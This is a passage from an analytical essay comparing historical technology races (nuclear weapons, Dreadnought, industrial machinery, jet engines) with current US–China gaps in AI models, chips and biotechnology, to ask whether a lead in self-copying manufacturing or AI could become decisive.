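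Katzke and Futerman's own example shows why a government might agree. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman reply that this leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back. They give each side a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

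Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less favourable numbers. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. A state certain that its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing, but any doubt makes racing the better choice. But they argue that a state's choice also influences its rival's. If racing would certainly make the rival race, holding back is better whenever it gives more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

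The dispute therefore depends largely on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could verify an agreement on superintelligence, because such a project would be large and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. A nanofactory project might be neither large nor easy to tell apart from civilian work. Phoenix thought that a government could develop a nanofactory in secret by hiring little-known physicists and chemists whose absence no one would notice. If so, an agreement would be hardest to verify for the technology that could turn a few months' lead into the largest gap.

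## What past technology races show

No state has had a self-copying factory while its rivals had none, so evidence about how such leads end has to come from other technologies. The relevant facts in each case are how long the lead was, how the laggard caught up, whether the leader tried to prevent it, and whether the technology was still improving.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later, in August 1949. American officials had expected a longer lead. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), an intelligence paper from the late 1940s, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never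 succeed. But the Soviet test came twenty months after the date the Soviet government had set in 1946, according to the historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

Soviet spies supplied much of the design for the Soviet atomic bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites an estimate that they delivered 10,000 typewritten pages, and writes that this probably saved the Soviet project one to two years. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which Soviet scientists might otherwise not have learned until 1945. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sent a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, decided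 to copy it because his government wanted a bomb quickly.

American secrecy also revealed information to the Soviets. In 1940 they noticed that the names of leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the physicists must be working on a bomb. In August 1945 the American government published an official history of the bomb project, to define what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor, and the second omitted that sentence. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

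The Soviet Union found uranium harder to get than drawings. The United States and Britain had set up a trust to buy up the world's ore. In December 1945, Groves calculated that the trust's countries controlled 97% of the world's uranium output (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). State Department records show that the committee overseeing the trust thought the low-grade Soviet deposits would need a revolution in extraction technique. But a Soviet search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their occupation zone in Germany. Ord concludes that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to have controlled the supply for long.

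By 1951 the Soviet programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. The Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000 at its peak, according to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Copying the American bomb therefore saved the Soviets research but not labour. Almost four years passed between Fuchs's description of the bomb and the first Soviet test, while they found ore, built reactors and plants, and closed their first plutonium reactor for a year because of faults. A lagging power that stole plans for a robot factory would have a similar wait, but one that stole a nanofactory itself might not.

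### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, describes how the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a nuclear strike on Moscow because he thought a more destructive war was otherwise inevitable.

The United States was less able to carry out an atomic attack on the Soviet Union than its monopoly suggests. It had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the period. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a simulated attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe within two to six months.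 A military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

Many Americans also disliked the idea of striking first. Gentile, writing on the period's air strategy, finds that leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the ideal of never striking first. Truman approved plans to use atomic weapons in a war but said he prayed he would never have to use them.

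The American nuclear monopoly ended just as it was becoming useful. The stock of bombs had doubled about every seven and a half months since 1945, so the United States built 70% of its 1949 stock in that year. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 could reasonably think they would soon be in a much stronger position, and a leader that overestimates its lead in this way may wait too long to use it.

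The United States kept a large lead in nuclear weapons after its monopoly ended. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for about three bombs, so it was behind by almost 60 to one. Its stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s. Long before then, however, the Soviet Union could destroy enough American cities that the ratio mattered much less.

### The hydrogen bomb

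The Soviet test led to a race for the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion fuel. Truman responded to the test in January 1950 by announcing that the United States would develop the new weapon. Two government scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it, but Truman did not try this.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts. Both are shorter than the four-year American lead in atomic bombs. The Soviets already had reactors, trained staff and uranium mines, and had started research on fusion weapons in the 1940s.

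Which country was ahead also depends on the milestone. The hydrogen device the United States tested in 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet Union dropped a full hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in 1955, six months before the United States did, although the Americans had possessed usable hydrogen bombs since 1954.

Hydrogen bombs also became about as powerful as was useful almost at once. In 1954 the United States tested one that was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Engineers could make larger bombs, but the extra power added little to a country's ability to destroy cities. Holloway writes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of each nuclear power understood that nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others understood it too. The competition moved to missiles.

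### HMS *Dreadnought*

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and it was faster than any of them. Britain owned far more of the older battleships than any other country, so it lost the most when the new ship made them obsolete. Critics complained that Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start. But the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so Britain could not have protected its old fleet by waiting.

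Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's. Britain had kept some details secret, but mainly relied on building more ships. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed *Dreadnought* through, also suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour, and King Edward VII told him he must be mad. Talks on limiting the two fleets failed in 1912.

Designs improved so quickly that *Dreadnought* was outclassed within a few years, yet Britain stayed ahead. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, it had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 21. The new design had made older ships obsolete, but Britain's shipyards could still build more of the new ones than Germany's could. A nanofactory might make the shipyards obsolete too, which would give a lagging power with little existing industry a better chance than Germany had.

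Kokotajlo uses this period to argue that a sufficiently advanced power could have conquered the world. He claims one ship of a new type could defeat all older ships combined. This overstates *Dreadnought*'s advantage, since Germany still thought six older battleships worth taking to Jutland.

### Britain's attempt to keep its machines

The industrial revolution is a closer parallel to general-purpose manufacturing, because it gave Britain better ways to make many kinds of goods, including machines. Britain tried to keep these methods to itself. A 1719 law banned recruiting skilled workers to go abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery.

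Britain's laws against the emigration of skilled artisans and the export of machinery slowed copying but did not stop it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright patented it. Other people smuggled drawings and parts. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the remaining restrictions on machinery exports in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

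By then Britain was several decades ahead, but its rivals then grew much faster. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that between 1880 and 1913 manufacturing output rose more than sixfold in the United States and fivefold in Germany, but by less than three quarters in Britain. These figures imply doubling times of about 12, 14 and 41 years. Britain's share of the world's manufacturing fell from 23% to 14%, below the shares of both rivals, although Germany still made about a quarter less per person than Britain.

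The technology kept improving, and some improvements helped the laggards more than the leader. Britain could not know in advance which of its inventions would be most valuable to other countries. In the 1870s, two English cousins invented a way to make good steel from iron ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had a lot of this ore and overtook Britain in steel in the 1890s. An English chemist made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German firms, which had more university-trained chemists, dominated the industry before 1914.

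### Countries that did and did not catch up

Most countries took far longer than Germany and the United States to catch up with Britain, and many never did. In 1800 income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2% in 1900, by Bairoch's estimates, as British machine-made cloth replaced handmade cloth. Under British rule, India could not set tariffs to protect its industry, though historians disagree about how much difference tariffs would have made.

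Bostrom says a country that lacks the skills and equipment to use the leader's methods is like a cyclist too far behind the others to shelter from the wind.

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They found that the delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has shrunk over time, but the difference in how widely countries then use them has grown. Even if B's first nanofactory started soon after A's, B could still fall behind if it could not afford the energy and equipment to run many nanofactories.

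After 1945, Japan, South Korea and China showed how fast a lagging country can grow. The table shows their output per person as a share of the American level, based on Angus Maddison's data.

| Country | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% in 1950 | 81% in 1990 |
| South Korea | 11% in 1960 | 63% in 2008 |
| China | 5% in 1978 | 22% in 2008 |

Japan, South Korea and China all bought, licensed and copied foreign technology. The United States helped Japan and South Korea, which it wanted as allies, by opening its markets to them. It banned almost all trade with China until the early 1970s, and China grew fastest only after it began reforms and opened to foreign business in 1978.

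Japan had the most to copy in 1950, but it caught up fastest in the 1960s, when it rose from 35% to 65% of the American level. This suggests that the ability to absorb technology mattered at least as much as the amount available. Japan fell back after 1990 and never closed the last fifth of the gap.

These countries were also catching up with a leader that grew slowly. Japanese output per person grew by about 9% a year in the 1960s, while American output per person grew by about 3%. If the American rate had been 10%, Japan would have fallen further behind even in its best decade.

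### Jet engines

The first jet engines spread quickly. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939, Britain in 1941 and the United States, using a British design, in 1942. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene engine to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied it for the MiG-15 fighter, which entered service in 1949 and was fighting American jets over Korea the next year.

China had much more trouble with a later British engine, the Spey, which entered airline service in 1964. Rolls-Royce sold China a licence to make it in 1975, taught its engineers and helped it assemble the first examples. British secrecy therefore can't explain why China did not produce a version entirely from Chinese-made parts until the early 2000s, nearly thirty years later.

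Modern jet engines are hard to copy because their turbine blades have to survive gas hotter than their own melting point. Cooler air flowing through tiny channels inside the blades keeps them from melting. Since the 1980s manufacturers have also grown some blades as single crystals of metal, which are stronger at high temperatures. A laggard can cut up a blade to learn its shape and composition, but has to find out by trial and error how to make thousands without defects.

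The leading companies have also kept improving their engines. By the early 2020s China was using its own engines in the J-20 stealth fighter, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a French and American company. Gilli and Gilli's argument that modern weapons are hard to copy therefore fits engines well. Yet the gap lasted for decades without self-reinforcing growth, so a long lead is not evidence that the leader's technology is accelerating.

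### Bostrom's table of lags

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. The table gives those dates, his estimates of the lag between the superpowers, and the next country to get each technology.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Next country | Lag between the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | Britain, 1952 | 49 months |
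| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | Britain, 1957 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | France, 1965 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | China, 2003 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | Britain, 1979 | 60 months |

Bostrom calls the lags very approximate. He dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953 but measures the lag to the full hydrogen bomb of 1955. The one-month lag in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and a 15-minute American flight that did not reach orbit. The first American orbit came ten months after Gagarin's. The missile dates are for deployment, but the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile about 15 months before the United States did.

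He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. But the short lags are all for rockets, which both countries had been developing since the 1940s, partly from captured German designs. These lags show how close two determined rivals can stay, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a country can catch up from behind. The third country to succeed took between five and 42 years. A country that was behind could also overtake another. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France, but its first fusion bomb a year before France did.

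Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely, because they need no new factories. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. They kept the ideas secret, but academics discovered them independently and had published them by 1978, so Britain's lead lasted only a few years.

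Bostrom uses these lags to estimate how many AI projects could become superintelligent at the same time. If the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would probably be in transition at once. If it took about a year, either outcome would be possible.

Even in the last case, the leader could win decisively. Bostrom supposes that a project needs nine months to reach the point where AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead would finish in month 12, but its rival would not reach the first point until month 15. Because growth accelerates, a constant lead in time produces a widening gap in capability, so the result depends more on the assumed acceleration than on the historical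 lags.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thinks possible but unlikely. The United States, by contrast, would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined.

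### How far the comparison holds

None of the technologies in Bostrom's table copied itself or sped up its own design. An atomic bomb cannot build another bomb, and a satellite does little to help engineers design the next one. Britain's early industry came closest, because its machine tools made parts for more machine tools, but even at its fastest it took more than twenty years to double. With a doubling time of 25 years, a 50-year lead produces a gap of only four to one, which a faster-growing rival can close. Germany's and America's success in catching up with Britain is therefore weak evidence that a lagging power could recover from a gap of thousands to one.

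Famous races are also a biased sample. Bostrom's table includes only technologies that both superpowers eventually got, which makes lags look shorter than they were. The Soviet Union, for example, tried to land people on the Moon and never did. Ord notes that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, but only the United States had one by the end of the war. On the other hand, people remember races because the rivals tried hard, and many technologies spread without much of a contest. For example, several countries developed radar independently in the 1930s.

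In some races, one side greatly overestimated the other. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, although Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build one. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, later recalled that a 1961 intelligence estimate had put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. A state that thinks it is behind may therefore be speeding up to catch a rival that is actually behind it or barely competing.

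The hardest problem is converting lags in slow technologies into lags in fast ones. Kokotajlo argues that a power 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI made progress 10 times faster, he reasons, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months would be. He doubts that spying and leaks would speed up nearly as much, and points out that the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. He thinks Britain failed to keep its machines secret because secrets leak far more from a whole economy than they would from a single AI project.

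The Soviet example supports only part of this argument. Spies delivered the design within months of the first American test, and the Soviets spent most of the next four years getting uranium and making plutonium. If robots sped up mining and construction as much as AI sped up research, the Soviet lag of 49 months would shrink to five months at ten times the speed, and to 15 days at 100 times. If only the leader's work sped up, the laggard would still need 49 months. In that time, a leader whose factories doubled every year would grow to have 17 factories for each one the laggard had. If they doubled every month, one kilogram of factory would grow to a billion tonnes nine months before the laggard started.

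## What today's contests in AI, chips and biotechnology show

Three contests between the United States and China each share a feature with a race in general-purpose manufacturing, which nobody can yet measure. In AI, models help to develop their successors. In chips, supply limits how many AI workers a country can run, much as factories would limit how much it could build. In biotechnology, living cells copy themselves. Chip plants and data centres can't, so none of these contests is likely to produce a gap of thousands to one within months. But they show how long a lead lasts while the technology is improving quickly and the leader is trying to protect it.

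### How far behind Chinese AI models are

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to measure how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch AI's newer scores, Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, is about a point above o3.

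Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their files, while the leading American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a more recent, though indirect, measure of China's position. Epoch AI found that open models were on average four months and eight points behind closed ones between January and May 2026, compared with three months and about seven points in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

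The four-month estimate favors the open models because it counts them as level unless the closed model is clearly better. If an open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points also equal almost seven months of progress.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent measurement, using a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a fairer comparison uses each model's lag on the day its files became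 public.

| Open-weight model | Country | Files released | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

China's lag has therefore shrunk since May 2024, although it lengthened during 2025 before shortening again in 2026. Some forecasts expect another reversal. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could lengthen the lag to nine months.

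The measured lag of open AI models depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills.

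Even a short lag can leave a large difference on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a test of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. Kimi never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

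Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so by the formula for self-copying factories, they could complete tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long, which matches Mozilla's figure. But the open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, and if both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla campaigns for open software and the lags in the table do not shrink steadily.

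News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a scale is usually arbitrary. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a gap of only 5% but more than six months of progress at the recent pace.

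All these measures cover only released models. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is longer than measured.

### How far behind China is in computing

China is much further behind in computing power than in AI models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The three buildings in operation appear to hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, which together compute about as fast as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The true number could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

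The Chinese data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

A shortage of electricity doesn't explain this. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that the United States will have 56 by the end of 2026, a gap of a little over two to one, far smaller than 14 to one.

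China is short of good AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips will therefore provide about 25 times less computing power in total than Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. If Huawei is four years behind now, a 25-fold gap implies that Nvidia's output has doubled about every ten months. If Nvidia continues at that pace, Huawei will have to grow just as fast to keep the gap at four years.

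Epoch AI's longer report on Huawei shows how a laggard can catch up in one respect while falling further behind in another. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Chinese factories make, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei by then, up from nearly three times now. Nvidia would therefore produce about 100 times (11 times nine) as much computing as Huawei could with Chinese memory alone. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories made, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only 11% as much computing.

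### Lithography, smuggling and export controls

American export controls cause much of this gap. The densest chips require extreme ultraviolet machines to print their circuits, and China can't buy these from ASML, the only company that sells them. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to use an older kind of machine. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process Nvidia is moving to at Taiwan's TSMC fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced machines in useful numbers until after 2030.

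China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool used to print the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML itself needed many years to get from a prototype to a machine it could sell.

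Huawei also hopes to get round the problem by stacking layers of circuits instead of printing smaller ones. Fortune (2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC, and reported that Huawei plans to make what it calls 1.4-nanometre chips this way by 2031, three years after TSMC. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start stacking in 2028, two years before Huawei's first AI chip of this kind, and Nvidia's layers will be denser.

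Smuggling has helped Huawei considerably. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, despite the controls. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Other companies smuggle in finished chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 the most likely figure.

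The United States has also undermined its own export controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 and about twice as fast as Huawei's newest AI chip.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that defends the export controls, calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. This is good evidence that the controls hold Huawei back, though some of the gap comes from Nvidia's progress. It is weaker evidence that the controls will work for decades, because they give Chinese companies a protected market and a strong reason to develop their own machines.

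Chinese companies still prefer to train their models on Western chips, according to Epoch AI, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek ran into persistent problems in 2025 when it tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Running a model is easier than training one because fewer chips have to work together without a fault.

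### Why the gap in models is so much smaller

A gap in computing doesn't produce an equal gap in test scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch AI's index takes about 15% more effective compute. At that rate, 25 times as much computing would add 23 points, or about 20 months of progress. The measured gap of eight points corresponds to only three times as much computing.

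The main reason for the difference is probably that China has far more computing power than Huawei produces in a year. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rent abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. If the American share is 74%, as in the White House's figures, China has about 16%, and the gap is less than five to one. A gap of that size would correspond to about 11 points, not far from the eight that Epoch AI measured. This rough calculation suggests that the small gap in models is less puzzling than it first appears.

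Another reason is that a follower can train a good model with much less computing than the first company to reach that level. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, an American model released more than six months earlier, although training Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as much computing. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and its maker may have used its chips inefficiently. Better algorithms can explain only a small part of the difference. If their efficiency triples every year, they would have cut the computing needed by less than half between the two releases.

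A follower can also skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. They think distillation deserves the most attention, because it plausibly has a large effect and American companies could do a good deal to prevent it.

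### If AI did most of the research

Today, a company with fewer chips than its rivals can partly make up for the shortage with good engineers. If AI systems did most of the research, they would need chips to run, so a country short of chips would also be short of researchers.

If research speed rises with the square root of computing, as in Gan's model, a rival with a 25th of the leader's computing would do research at a fifth of the leader's speed. A rival with 16% of the world's computing, against the leader's 74%, would work at a little under half the leader's speed. If each rival started six months behind and could copy nothing, then after a year the first would trail by about 16 months of the leader's progress and the second by about 12.

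How much the rival could copy would therefore matter even more than it does now. Distillation works only if the leader lets outsiders use its best models. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A leader can cut off its rivals within days, but it may have to cut off its own customers for a while too.

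Companies that keep their models closed may also gain an advantage that nobody can copy from the models' answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that these companies will dominate at least one technical area, perhaps by training on feedback from their own users. A company with many users would then improve its models faster and attract more users.

The small gap in AI models is poor evidence of what would happen after a breakthrough, because it arose while American companies were selling access to their best models, publishing some of their results and using mostly human researchers. The gap in computing is a better guide to how a rival would do on its own.

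### Whether an American lead would last

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, and that China would need about 12 months to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Most measurements of the lead fall within or close to the four-to-eight-month range. The 12-month estimate is harder to test, because no leading country has ever stopped. Once China had little left to copy, it would have to close the rest of the gap through its own development, and its shortage of chips suggests that this would be slow. But a rival that secretly had more chips, or had stolen the leader's latest model, could catch up much faster.

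The Project's "Plan A", as Gan describes it, relies on an agreement between the two countries, rather than on the lead, to keep the United States safe. They would agree in 2029 not to race, pause together in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and start again in 2040. A lead of four to eight months would be far too short for one side to pause alone for five years.

Anthropic is more confident that the United States and its allies can stay ahead. It argues that their main task is "to avoid squandering our advantage" by making it easier for China to catch up, above all by giving it access to computing. The state of Huawei's chips supports this argument. But Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit from the restrictions it recommends.

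In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that such leads don't last because AI is software and spreads quickly. Many politicians and companies want to drop safety rules so that their country can stay ahead, but Abiri argues this would trade safety for an advantage that disappears within months. The main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

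That fall ended in early 2025, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest at about that time. The gap then widened again. On Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, which may not be comparable, it averaged 10% to 15% in the year before June 2026. So the period Abiri chose made the lead look more fragile than it has proved.

Abiri is right that no single advance stays exclusive for long. The best Chinese models have usually matched American ones within a year, but by then American companies had released something better, so the American lead has lasted for years. Whether that lead justifies giving up safety rules depends on what a country could do with a few months' advantage. At the present pace of improvement, it could probably do little that would be decisive, but the same lead would matter far more if progress sped up.

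China may also be trying to win a different contest. In testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan agreed that China's best models were several months or more behind. But he said Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government, rather than to build AI as generally capable as people. A country that got robots into its factories first could lead in general-purpose manufacturing even if its models were slightly worse.

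### The biotechnology commission's warning

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, has made one of the strongest official claims that a lead could be permanent. In its April 2025 report, the commission predicted that biotechnology would have a "ChatGPT moment" and warned that if China reached it first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years and wanted the United States to innovate faster and to slow China down.

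ChatGPT's history suggests that competitors can catch up quickly after a breakthrough. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and had few serious competitors at first. Other American companies caught up within about a year, and on Epoch AI's index a Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months.

The commission's main evidence is China's rapid rise after treating biotechnology as a priority for 20 years. Other figures also show this rise. Norstella, a company that tracks drug development, counted about 160 new drugs entering development in China in 2015 and more than 1,250 in 2024, compared with about 1,440 in the United States. In 2024, roughly a third of the experimental drugs that large pharmaceutical companies licensed from others came from China, up from almost none five years earlier. Harvard's Belfer Center compared five technologies in 2025 and judged that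 China's best immediate chance of overtaking the United States was in biotechnology.

These figures are good evidence that the United States could lose its lead, but they do little to show that a country can never recover a lost lead, because China itself started far behind. China caught up through methods such as hiring scientists with experience abroad, making drugs for foreign companies and approving clinical trials faster. The United States could use the same methods if it fell behind.

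Dependence on a rival's factories is a better reason for concern. In a 2024 survey by an American trade association, 79% of 124 biotechnology companies had at least one contract with a Chinese manufacturer. The companies thought changing suppliers could take up to eight years, which would be a long delay but not a permanent loss. In the meantime, China could use this dependence to put pressure on the United States during a crisis. In December 2025 Congress passed the Biosecure Act, which limits federal agencies' purchases from certain Chinese biotechnology companies and from firms that use them.

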